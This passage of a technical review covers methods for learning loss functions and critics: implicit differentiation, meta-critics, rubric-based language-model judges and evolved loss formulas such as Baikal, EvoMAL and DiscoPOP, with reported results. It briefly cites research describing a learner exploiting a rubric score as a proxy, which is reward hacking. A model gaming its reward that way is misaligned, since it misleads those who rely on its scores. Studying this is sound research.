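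P′ = (I − αH)P − αB

Here I is the identity matrix, H contains the second derivatives of the learned loss with respect to θ, and B is the mixed derivative ∂²M/∂θ∂φ. Each step adds a new influence through B, and every later step multiplies the earlier influences by its own I − αH. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) uses this recursion for neural fields, networks that represent a signal such as an image.

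Such products can shrink or grow very quickly. In the one-parameter example, the factor for each step is 1 − 0.2φ. With φ = 1, the slope of the task loss with respect to φ is −0.32 after one step, −0.06 after ten and about −0.000000005 after fifty. With φ = 11, the factor is −1.2, and the slope after fifty steps is about 1.4 billion. An outer loop would barely change φ when the slope is that small, and would change it far too much when the slope is that large.

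Memory is another obstacle. Gao (2023) points out in *Meta-learning to Optimise* that working backwards from the task loss requires the learner's parameters at every step, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the run. A learner with 10 million parameters and a run of 10,000 steps would require storing 100 billion numbers. Working forwards avoids this by updating P along with the learner. But P has one entry for every pair of learner and loss-network parameters, or 18 billion entries for the same learner and a loss network the size of ML3's. Wu and colleagues could work forwards with little memory because they tuned only two settings.

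Computation also grows, because each outer update requires a long inner run. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 outer steps for their schedules. At a horizon of 20,000 inner steps, this would take 100 million inner steps in total.

One common shortcut drops all second derivatives, replacing I − αH with I and B with zero. *Optimization Encoders* can use this shortcut because the parameters that its outer loop trains also appear directly in the outer loss. The parameters of a learned loss affect the task loss only through B, so the shortcut would leave them with no gradient. *Celo2* (2026), which learns update rules rather than losses, avoids second derivatives by estimating the outer gradient with evolution strategies. These try random changes to the parameters and compare the results, so they don't require backpropagation through the inner run.

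### Differentiating at the end point

Implicit differentiation avoids the long path by using only its end. Suppose the learner has trained until it reaches a minimum θ* of the learned loss, where the slope ∂M/∂θ is zero. A small change in φ moves the minimum, but the slope at the new minimum must also be zero. This gives

H ∂θ*/∂φ + B = 0, and therefore ∂θ*/∂φ = −H⁻¹B

with H and B taken at the minimum. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) puts the contrast clearly: unrolling differentiates the path that the algorithm takes, while implicit differentiation works with the conditions that define the solution. The computer can therefore forget the earlier steps.

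Suppose a learner has to predict one number, t, and has two labels for it, a correct 2 and a mistaken 6. The learned loss is (t − 2)² + k(t − 6)², where k is the weight of the second label. With k = 1, the learner settles at the minimum, t* = 4. The second derivative of the learned loss with respect to t, H, is 4, and its mixed derivative with respect to t and k, B, is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4, so the slope of t* with respect to k is −B/H = 1. The task loss (t − 2)² has slope 4 with respect to t, so its slope with respect to k is 4 × 1 = 4. Because this slope is positive, the outer loop lowers k, which moves the learner towards the correct label.

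The same calculation gives zero for the earlier loss φ(1 − θ)². A learner that converges ends at 1 whatever φ is, so B is zero there. Gao lists this as a limitation, because implicit differentiation cannot learn step sizes. For learned losses it is also an advantage, because the outer gradient favors a change in the loss only if the change moves the point where training ends.

The difficulty is H⁻¹. For a learner with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Software can multiply H by a vector without writing H out, however, and such products are enough to approximate the inverse with a series. For a single curvature h between 0 and 2, the series is

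1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

If h is 0.5, the first 15 terms add up to almost exactly 2, the right answer, but if h is 0.01, they add up to only 14 instead of 100. A truncated series therefore underestimates the loss's influence in shallow directions, the same directions that a short horizon neglects. The method also assumes that the learner has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. *NoiseRater* (2026), which learns to value noise samples for training diffusion models, guarantees the inverse in its proof by assuming that the inner loss is strongly convex. The losses of deep networks are generally not strongly convex.

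### A loss learned on rotated digits

In *Loss Function Learning for Domain Generalization by Implicit Gradient* (2022), Gao, Gouk and colleagues were the first, to their knowledge, to learn a loss this way. They wanted classifiers that still work when the images change style, for example from photographs to sketches. Their loss was a polynomial in the label and the prediction with only 12 parameters, partly because they expected a neural network loss to fit the training task too closely.

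They learned the loss on handwritten digits rotated to six angles, from 0 to 75 degrees. In each outer round they trained six small networks, each on five of the angles, and measured each network's cross-entropy on the angle left out of its training. They then used implicit differentiation, with the series cut off after 15 iterations, to compute the update to the loss. Once the loss was learned, they froze it and used it in place of cross-entropy to train much larger networks on other images.

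On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the learned loss raised average accuracy on the unseen style from 78.9% to 84.4%. Gao and colleagues also tested the loss on DomainBed, a benchmark that gives every method the same budget for tuning its settings, and compared their results with published ones for cross-entropy.

| Image collection in DomainBed | Accuracy with cross-entropy | Accuracy with the learned loss |
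|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 51.0% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| ColoredMNIST | 51.5% | 52.0% |

The learned loss did better on all six, but the gain on PACS shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. DomainBed used both a larger network and more careful tuning, so it isn't clear which reduced the gain. When Gao and colleagues ran cross-entropy on PACS themselves within DomainBed, it scored 83.9%, which is 1.6 points below the published figure, a larger difference than the 0.9-point gain. In the same runs, label smoothing reached 84.9% and focal loss 84.6%, so hand-written repairs provided part of the benefit.

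Still, this is better evidence than ML3's sine curves. The loss was learned on small images of digits and helped with photographs of animals and household objects. Because the losses were tuned equally, a difference in step size is a less likely explanation for the improvement. The advantage was less consistent when the networks trained on only one style, where the learned loss beat cross-entropy on three of four collections but lost by about two points on VLCS.

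Gao's thesis also reports that on new PACS images in the styles used for training, the learned loss scored 98.96% and cross-entropy 99.34%. On unseen styles, the learned loss scored 84.4% and cross-entropy 81.5%. The outer loop had rewarded only performance on unseen angles, and the loss it produced slightly lowered accuracy on familiar styles while raising it on unfamiliar ones, compared with cross-entropy. This fits the idea of judging a loss by its results, but it also means that whoever chooses the test in the outer loop also decides what kind of performance will be reduced in exchange.

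### Later work

More recent methods have changed what the outer loop learns. In ML3, every learner starts from random parameters and follows ordinary gradient descent, so all of the improvement has to come from the loss. Raymond's 2025 thesis includes a few-shot method, Neural Procedural Bias Meta-Learning, that learns the starting parameters, the update rule and the loss together and adapts them to each task. Few-shot training is short by design, which avoids short-horizon bias, but a loss adapted to particular starting parameters and a particular update rule may be harder to reuse with a different learner. Raymond also objects that networks like ML3's are hard to interpret, and the thesis explores losses written as readable formulas and losses that keep changing during training.

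Much of meta-learning takes the loss as given. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives a formal account of the field in which the definition of each task includes its loss and its data. The outer loop learns knowledge that the tasks share, such as good starting parameters, and the inner loop adapts it to each task's loss. ML3 instead tries to put the shared knowledge into the loss.

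## The case for a critic that is told which task it is supervising

A loss network like ML3's receives a prediction and the right answer, which aren't enough to determine whether the task is to fit a sine wave or a straight line. It also needs a right answer for every prediction it scores. A task-conditioned critic, which also receives a description or some examples of the task, could in principle remove both limits. Its supporters regard supervision as a skill that transfers between tasks, much as an experienced teacher can mark a new exercise after seeing a few model answers. In their view, the critic should hold the knowledge that tasks share, and each new learner can start from random parameters.

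### Meta-critic networks

Sung and colleagues built such a critic by extending their one-move game, in which the reward r is minus a hidden loss, to many tasks at once. Three kinds of network take part:

- The task encoder reads the few labelled examples of a task one after another and condenses them into three numbers, written z.
- The critic takes an input x, the learner's guess ŷ and z, and outputs a prediction of the reward, Q(x, ŷ, z).
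- The learner takes only x and outputs ŷ.

Every task has its own learner, but all tasks share one encoder and one critic. Training alternates between two updates. Each learner changes its parameters to raise Q(x, ŷ, z) for its own task. The critic and the encoder change theirs to lower

Σ (Q(x, ŷ, z) − r)²

where the sum runs over the tasks.

Each example enters the encoder as an input, an answer and a reward. In reinforcement learning these are the states, actions and rewards from the learner's recent past, so z describes the learner as well as the task. For supervised learning, Sung and colleagues got slightly better results by entering the right answer with a reward of zero, as if from a learner that makes no mistakes, so that z describes only the task.

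After this training, the encoder and the critic stay fixed. For a new task with, say, four labelled examples, the encoder turns the examples into z, and a new learner trains only on the critic's scores.

The frozen critic can also supervise unlabelled inputs, because Q does not take the right answer as an input. Suppose the new task is y = 2 sin(x), the encoder has produced a good z, and the critic predicts squared error perfectly. At x = π/2 the critic's score is then −(ŷ − 2)². If the learner outputs 1.5, the score is −0.25 and its slope with respect to ŷ is 1, so training raises the output. The same holds at every other x, so the learner can train on any number of unlabelled inputs.

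But a critic can score every guess correctly only if the right answer can be determined from x, z and the critic's own parameters. By the end of its training, the critic must therefore contain a solution to every task in the family, and the learner copies the relevant one. Sung and colleagues relate the method to distillation, in which one network trains on the outputs of another. If the encoder wrongly encodes the four examples as an amplitude of 3, the critic will push every prediction towards the wrong curve, and more unlabelled inputs will not reveal the mistake.

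### Tests on curves, slot machines and poles

The main baseline in these tests was MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. MAML keeps an ordinary fixed loss and learns the parameters from which the learner starts. Its inner loop takes a few gradient steps from these starting parameters on a task's labelled examples. The outer loop then adjusts the starting parameters to lower the updated learner's loss on other examples from the same task.

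Sung and colleagues trained their critic on 10,000 artificial tasks with 30,000 examples each. In one experiment, every task was a sine wave. In another, half were sine waves and half were straight lines. They then gave new learners a few examples of each of 100 new tasks and measured their mean squared error on further points.

| Method | Sines, 4 examples | Sines, 8 examples | Mixture, 4 examples | Mixture, 8 examples |
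|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training from scratch | 13.42 | 3.55 | 8.18 | 1.90 |
| MAML | 0.87 | 0.53 | 8.99 | 2.79 |
| Meta-critic | 0.42 | 0.09 | 7.91 | 0.86 |

The meta-critic had the lowest error throughout, but its lead on the mixture with four examples means little. The standard deviation there was 18.08, more than twice the mean, so some learners must have had very large errors. The lead with eight examples is more convincing. MAML did worse there than ordinary training, and Sung and colleagues explain that a single starting point has to be a compromise between sines and lines. The encoder does not have to compromise, since a simple classifier could tell from z alone, with 85% accuracy, which kind of curve a task involved.

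These tasks suit the method unusually well because three numbers are enough to describe any task in the mixture. Two define the sine or line, and the third can indicate which of the two it is. The critic also needed 300 million labelled examples before it could reduce the number a new learner needs by a handful. Training it is worthwhile only if a great many similar tasks will follow, and Sung and colleagues concede that a critic is inefficient for a single task.

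The results in reinforcement learning were weaker. One test used slot machines with several arms whose chances of paying out add up to one, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. With two arms and 15 pulls, the meta-critic's learners earned 0.74 per pull, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.75 for always choosing the best arm. With six arms and 25 pulls, they earned 0.32, compared with 0.29 for ordinary training and 0.41 for the best arm.

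In the other test, a learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The critic had trained on 1,000 tasks with poles of various lengths, and each new learner could play 100 games with a pole of a new length. Sung and colleagues counted a run as a success if the learner then kept the pole up for more than 195 steps in all ten test games. Only 26% of runs succeeded with the meta-critic, but that was far more than with the rival methods. The encoder's output varied smoothly with the length of the pole, even though the encoder was never given that length.

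### A critic that sees no labels

A critic that accurately predicts a hidden loss also reproduces that loss's faults. If the hidden loss is squared error on a logistic output, for example, even a perfect critic will give very little gradient after a confident mistake. *Learning to Learn via Self-Critique* (Antoniou and Storkey, 2019) therefore trains a critic for its effect on the learner. As in ML3, the outer loop changes the critic so that following it lowers the learner's later error, but this critic is not given the right answers.

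In Antoniou and Storkey's experiments, learners had to sort 75 unlabelled images into five classes after seeing one or five labelled images of each class. Most methods learn only from the labelled images, although the unlabelled ones also carry information. Antoniou and Storkey give the example of a learner whose only labelled cat sits on a white sofa and whose only labelled dog is next to a car. These two images don't show whether the classes depend on the animals or on their surroundings. Unlabelled pictures of cats in other places can help the learner separate the animals from their surroundings.

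The learner starts from parameters found by MAML++, a refined version of MAML, and takes five gradient steps on the cross-entropy of the labelled images. The critic then turns the learner's predictions for the 75 unlabelled images into a loss, and the learner takes one more gradient step on that loss before giving its final answers. The outer loop has access to the labels of the 75 images and uses the cross-entropy of the final answers to train the critic and the starting parameters together.

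Antoniou and Storkey looked at what one trained critic did to individual predictions. When one class clearly dominated, the critic pushed that class's probability almost to the maximum. When two classes were tied, it left them alone. In one case, two classes led the rest and differed by about ten percentage points, and the critic made them equal. A rule that only rewarded confidence would not have done this. However, these few chosen cases don't show how often the critic behaved this way.

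The critic can also receive information such as the learner's parameters or a description of the task that another network computes from the task's images. The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs, for a smaller and a larger learner.

| What the critic receives | Smaller, 1 label per class | Smaller, 5 labels per class | Larger, 1 label per class | Larger, 5 labels per class |
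|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 52.15% | 68.32% | 58.37% | 75.50% |
| Predictions | 52.52% | 70.84% | 62.86% | 77.07% |
| Predictions and task description | 54.84% | 70.95% | 62.29% | 77.64% |
| Predictions, task description and parameters | 54.24% | 71.85% | not tested | not tested |

The critic improved accuracy in every column, but the task description made a noticeable difference in only one, where it added 2.3 points and each figure has a margin of error of more than a point. In the other columns the task description changed accuracy by less than 0.6 points, and it made no clear difference on a collection of bird photographs. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the unlabelled images, which the learners without a critic hardly used. The comparison includes no hand-written label-free loss, so it can't show how much of the gain required a learned loss.

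### A loss that changes with the task

Baik, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning with Task-Adaptive Loss Function for Few-Shot Learning*, let the task alter the loss itself. Their loss is a small network with parameters φ. It receives a short summary of the learner's current state: the average cross-entropy on the labelled examples, the average parameter in each layer, and the average output for each class. A second network reads the same summary and produces two sets of numbers, γ and β, which rescale and shift the parameters of the loss:

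φ′ = γφ + β

The learner takes its next gradient step on the loss with parameters φ′, and the second network then computes new values of γ and β. The loss can therefore differ between tasks and between steps. If φ were adapted by gradient descent instead, the outer loop would also have to differentiate through the updates to φ. As in MAML, the outer loop measures each learner's cross-entropy on further examples of the task and uses the result to improve the starting parameters, the loss and the second network together.

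Baik and colleagues then switched the parts of the method on and off, using Mini-ImageNet with five labelled images per class.

| Loss in the inner loop | Labelled images only | Unlabelled images as well |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (MAML) | 64.99% | not tested |
| Learned loss with fixed φ | 67.42% | 68.24% |
| Learned loss with adapted φ | 68.56% | 70.52% |

Learning the loss added 2.4 points. Adapting its parameters added a further 1.1 points with labelled images only and 2.3 points when the loss could also use unlabelled ones. This is better evidence for adaptation than the Self-Critique results, but a loss that followed the same schedule for every task might have produced part of the gain, because the values of γ and β changed considerably from step to step and differed most between tasks at the last step.

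The full method also worked on unfamiliar material. After training on Mini-ImageNet, it classified bird species with 58.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for MAML, the same 5.5-point lead as on Mini-ImageNet. But the learned loss still depended on a hand-written one. When Baik and colleagues removed the cross-entropy from the summary, the learners generalised poorly.

### Judges that read a written rubric

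The encoders above turn a task into a few numbers, and they work only for tasks like those they were trained on. A language model can read a description of the task in ordinary words. Developers now use language models as judges that score another model's response to a prompt. Many judges also receive a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. According to *EvoRS* (2026), rubric methods began with broad principles and moved on to criteria for a particular task or prompt, and recent ones generate or revise the criteria automatically. DR Tulu, for example, revises its rubrics as the learner changes (*Rubrics on Trial*, 2026).

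Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. A language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a good reference answer to work from, and marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

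One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A response that applies the formula to the right patient data and then recommends the full 780 might meet one essential and one important criterion, for a reward of 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A response that meets every criterion except the optional one gets 0.94.

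The learner then trains by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This method samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and makes responses with a positive result more likely. If the group contained only the two responses above, the average would be 0.63 and the results would be −0.31 and +0.31.

In a simpler variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This did better than the weighted sum, and Gunjal and colleagues used it to test how much the information given to the judge matters. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They trained the learner, Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

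| What the judge receives besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric from a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric from a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

A judge with a good description of the task trained a much better learner than the same judge without one. Even a rubric written without expert help added eight points. In a separate comparison, using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using specific rubrics, which again suggests that the description has to fit the task. The importance labels mattered less, with another test scoring 37.2% with them and 38.8% without.

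These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench itself scores responses with rubrics, and GPT-4o mini was both the judge in training and the scorer on the benchmark. Gunjal and colleagues also trained the learner on science questions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. The relative gain over a judge without a rubric was at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

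A written description leaves a good deal to the judge's interpretation, so the same rubric can also produce different learners with different judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues with each of five judges. HealthBench scores rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the gap between the best and worst judges was slightly larger than the gain from training with the worst one.

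Large developers have taken up the approach. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria, though often only partially documented, in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), the DeepSeek-V4 model in training also serves as the judge and follows a rubric, while the judge for Kimi K3 writes its own rubric and then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of paired comparisons.

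### Accurate judges and useful judges

Sung and colleagues trained their critic for accuracy, while Antoniou and Storkey trained theirs for usefulness to the learner. The same choice arises with language-model judges, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the two aims can conflict. The study compared judges that mark each criterion true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of the two judge models, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet the learners trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Many of the differences were small, such as 0.269 against 0.261 on HealthBench.

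A likely explanation is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses, so it learns nothing from a group in which every response has the same reward. True-or-false marks produce many ties, and ratings break some of them. A slightly less accurate score can therefore be more useful if it separates responses that would otherwise get the same reward.

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, went further and trained a critic directly for usefulness. Their critic is a language model that reads the learner's first attempt at a problem and comments on it. The learner tries again, and both models receive a reward if the second answer is correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the learner reached 46.6% with this critic, compared with 39.6% when the critic was not trained and 36.6% with no critic. The method resembles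 the earlier Self-Critique, but its critic produces advice rather than a loss, and the learner also gets that advice during the test. The method needs an answer key during training, which limits it to problems whose answers a program can check.

### What a judge shares with the 2017 critic

In both cases one critic receives a task description, an input and an output, and returns a number that the learner tries to raise. The critic can supervise without being given the right answer to the question. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI tested this on mathematics problems. Their judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, estimated the probability that a final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. Training on its estimates raised the MATH-500 score of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and training on random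 rewards raised it by only 0.65 points, which could be chance.

This judge was about fifteen times the size of the learner and could presumably solve many of the problems itself. Like the meta-critic, it could supervise without labels because it already had much of the knowledge the learner needed. It did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the learner mostly failed. The judge was clearly overconfident on these problems, with an average estimate of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. The learner reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a learner trained with the answer key, but that difference could be due to chance.

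A judge gives less information per score than the 2017 meta-critic. The meta-critic is a differentiable function of the learner's output, so its gradient shows which way to change a prediction and how strongly. Methods like GRPO use only the judge's number, so the learner has to try several responses to find which changes help. But people can read and correct a rubric, which they can't do with the three numbers in z or the standard encoded in the parameters of a reward model trained on preferences.

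The most important difference is where the standard comes from. The meta-critic's rewards came from a hand-written loss, so anyone with fresh labelled examples could measure the critic's error. Agnihotri and Kapoor could detect overconfidence because mathematics problems have an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a key is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. But most medical advice has no hidden loss for the judge to predict. The rubric score is itself the objective, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that score as a proxy for quality that a learner may exploit.

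Researchers can still check a judge, but only against other judgements. Zhang and colleagues measure a judge's accuracy by how often it agrees with the majority of three stronger models. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether judges preferred answers approved by medical practitioners to deliberately altered versions, and found that rubrics helped judges of every size. Liu and colleagues treated disagreement between two judges as a warning sign and excluded the responses with the strongest disagreement from training. This raised the best HealthBench score from 0.339 to 0.364. They caution that the filter could remove cases in which one judge correctly flagged a danger that the other missed.

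## The case for searching for a formula and then freezing it

Nobody can tell from the parameters of ML3's loss network which output gets the lowest loss. Another approach also uses a program to find the loss, but the program searches among formulas, so the result fits on a line or two. Engineers then freeze the formula and use it like any hand-written loss, and people can still work out with pen and paper which output minimizes it.

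Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, think readability matters most when a loss is reused on a new problem, because people should be able to study it first. Reusing a formula also takes only a line or two of code.

### Evolving an expression tree

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019) used an early system of this kind, GLO (genetic loss-function optimisation), on image classifiers in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*. GLO stores each formula as a tree. The leaves are the label y, the predicted probability p and the numbers 1 and −1. The other nodes are the operations addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithm, square and square root. The tree for y ln p, the core of cross-entropy, has a multiplication node at the top, y and a logarithm node below it,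 and p below the logarithm.

GLO starts with 80 small random trees. It trains a network on each one for 2,000 steps, a tenth of a full run, and measures the network's accuracy on images held back from training. Trees whose networks are more accurate are more likely to become parents. Two parents produce offspring by swapping randomly chosen branches. For example, if y ln p and (y − p)² swap the branches ln p and y − p, the offspring are y(y − p) and (ln p)². The second no longer contains the label, y, so GLO gives it a score of zero without training a network. Random mutations change other nodes, and the six best trees pass to the next generation unchanged.

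A second search then finds coefficients for the best formula. It uses CMA-ES, which draws sets of coefficients from a bell-shaped distribution, tests each in a short training run, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets that did best.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one run of GLO found a formula that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen named Baikal, because its graph resembles the bed of the lake:

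Baikal = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ/pᵢ − ln pᵢ)

The sum runs over all n categories, and yᵢ is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others. The term yᵢ/pᵢ penalises a low probability on the right answer more heavily than cross-entropy does (100 instead of 4.6 at a probability of 0.01). The term −ln pᵢ applies to every category, so the loss also rises when the learner gives a wrong category a probability near zero.

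With two categories and probability p on the right one, the sum is 1/p − ln p − ln(1 − p). Its slope is zero when 2p² = 1, so the sum is smallest at p ≈ 0.71, even when the right category is certain. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen think that discouraging confidence this way makes the network less likely to overfit.

For n categories, the same calculation shows that Baikal is lowest when the right category gets a probability of 1/√n. With ten digits, that is 0.32, which leaves about 0.08 for each of the others. With a thousand categories, it is only 0.03. Anyone planning to reuse Baikal can work this out from the formula before training a network.

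Average accuracy on MNIST, over ten networks per loss, was 98.99% with cross-entropy, 99.33% with Baikal and 99.47% with Baikal's coefficients tuned. The advantage was larger with less training data. Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, although the search had never used those images. But every loss used the same step size on MNIST, 0.01, and when an untrained network gives each digit a probability of 0.1, Baikal's gradient with respect to the right digit's raw score is ten times cross-entropy's. Some of Baikal's faster learning may therefore come from larger steps.

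### Polynomials and tuned trees

Searching over trees wastes a lot of effort, because changing one node can turn a usable loss into one that goes to infinity. *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2020) proposed replacing tree search with TaylorGLO, which searches only among third-order polynomials in y and p. Eight numbers define each polynomial, and CMA-ES optimizes them together. A polynomial contains no division or logarithm, so it stays finite, and none of the training runs became unstable.

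The restriction has drawbacks. Since labels are either 0 or 1, the eight numbers reduce to five that affect training. The loss has one quadratic slope for right categories and another for wrong ones, and the two share their leading coefficient. The slope also stays finite as p approaches zero, so a very confident mistake gets almost no correction, as with squared error.

TaylorGLO beat cross-entropy on all four combinations of dataset and network that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen tested. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.0% with AlexNet and from 89.7% to 92.7% with AllCNN-C, but only from 91.5% to 91.7% with a more modern network.

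EvoMAL, the method of Raymond and colleagues, again represents formulas as trees but tunes their coefficients by gradient descent. The search runs for 50 generations of 25 trees each. EvoMAL puts a weight close to 1 on every link of a tree, which turns the formula into a tiny network. It adjusts these weights with the two loops of ML3 for 250 outer steps, usually with one inner step each. It then trains a learner on the tuned formula for 500 steps and uses the learner's error rate as the formula's score.

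Before giving a formula a test run, EvoMAL takes some predictions from an untrained network and adjusts them directly to minimise the formula. If they don't become more accurate, it rejects the formula. It also skips formulas that duplicate earlier ones, so only about a quarter need a test run. According to Raymond and colleagues, GLO needed about 171 days of computing on one graphics processor to find a loss for a small CIFAR-10 network, while EvoMAL needs 1.7 days on average.

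### One discovered formula, term by term

Raymond and colleagues analyse a formula that EvoMAL found in more than one form:

φ₀ |ln(φ₁(yp + ε))|

The constant ε is 0.0000001 and only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. For a wrong category, y is 0, so the expression is constant and has no gradient. Wrong categories still lose probability when the right one gains it, because the probabilities must add up to one. The factor φ₀ multiplies the whole loss, so it acts like a step size.

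The absolute value and φ₁ together determine which probability minimises the loss. If φ₁ is 1, the logarithm is never positive (ignoring ε), and the absolute value turns it into −ln p, which is cross-entropy. If φ₁ is 1.25, the loss reaches zero at p = 0.8 and then rises again. Training then pushes a learner that assigns 0.95 to the right answer back towards 0.8, an effect that Raymond and colleagues compare to label smoothing.

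For a yes-or-no question with φ₁ = 1.25, the expected loss has the same slope as cross-entropy's for reports between 0.2 and 0.8, apart from the factor φ₀. A learner therefore does best to report any true probability in that range honestly. The formula is thus a proper loss except that the best report never goes outside the range, so a true probability of 0.95 is best reported as 0.8. Baikal distorts reports much more, with a best report of about 0.57 when the true probability is 0.7.

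### EvoMAL against cross-entropy

Raymond and colleagues evolved a loss for each of seven networks on CIFAR-10. They then used each loss unchanged on CIFAR-100, which has similar images but a hundred classes. The table gives error rates averaged over five runs.

| Network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, EvoMAL | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, loss from CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
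| AlexNet | 15.44% | 14.37% | 52.62% | 53.24% |
| VGG-16 | 7.71% | 6.87% | 30.25% | 31.15% |
| AllCNN-C | 7.61% | 6.97% | 28.30% | 28.07% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.58% | 5.28% | 24.74% | 23.26% |
| PreResNet | 6.61% | 6.55% | 29.08% | 28.99% |
| WideResNet | 5.48% | 4.84% | 22.93% | 22.38% |
| SqueezeNet | 8.38% | 7.96% | 31.78% | 31.66% |

EvoMAL had the lower error in every row on CIFAR-10, although the difference for PreResNet is well within the variation between runs. The losses transferred less reliably to CIFAR-100. Only ResNet-18 and WideResNet improved by more than half a point, and the losses for AlexNet and VGG-16 did worse than cross-entropy. Raymond and colleagues suspect that those losses had fitted CIFAR-10 too closely. When they evolved losses directly on CIFAR-100, WideResNet improved only slightly and PyramidNet's error rose from 25.3% to 26.6%.

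The comparison with other learned losses better supports the case for formulas. ML3's loss for ResNet-18 also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but its error was 60.0% when it was transferred to CIFAR-100. A formula from the same evolutionary search as EvoMAL's, but without coefficient tuning, had an error of 23.7%, close to EvoMAL's 23.3%. Something about the formulas, perhaps just their simplicity, helped them transfer.

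The gains are smaller than in earlier papers. Raymond and colleagues attribute this to having carefully tuned the step size and the length of training for cross-entropy. In their tests, TaylorGLO reduced the error on AllCNN-C by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 in Gonzalez and Miikkulainen's own experiment.

### Asking a language model for the formula

Evolutionary searches combine operations blindly, whereas a language model trained on many papers about losses can propose one that at least looks sensible. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to propose losses.

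The first test of the search used CIFAR-10. GPT-4 began with label smoothing, tuned it, moved on to a version of squared error, and then combined the two, which gave better results. The three best losses also worked in longer training runs and with other networks.

The main target was preference training, in which a language model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Let ρ be the rise in the better response's log-probability since the start of training, minus the rise in the other's. The standard loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO) is ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = βρ and β is a fixed scale. This loss falls steadily as ρ rises, that is, as training shifts the model towards the better response.

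GPT-4 received several known losses as code, together with their scores, and proposed a new one. After automatic checks, Lu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the proposal. They scored it on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 itself grades out of ten, and added the score to the next prompt. They tested about 100 losses and singled out one, which they named DiscoPOP:

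(1 − s) ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) + s e⁻ˣ, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ))

When x is well below zero, the weight s is close to 0 and the formula behaves like DPO's loss. When x is well above zero, s is close to 1 and the formula behaves like the exponential e⁻ˣ. The constant τ sets how abruptly the formula switches between the two.

The switch can make the loss rise near x = 0, where it ought to fall, and few people would have designed that on purpose. At x = 0, DPO's loss is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1, so moving from one to the other pushes the loss up. The slope there is 0.077/τ − 0.75, which is positive for any τ below about 0.1. Every pair starts at x = 0 because the learner has not changed yet, so with τ at 0.05, the first gradient step moves the learner towards the worse response. The loss also has a shallow dip near x = −0.12, where a pair could get stuck, and it falls steadily only once x is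 past 0.07.

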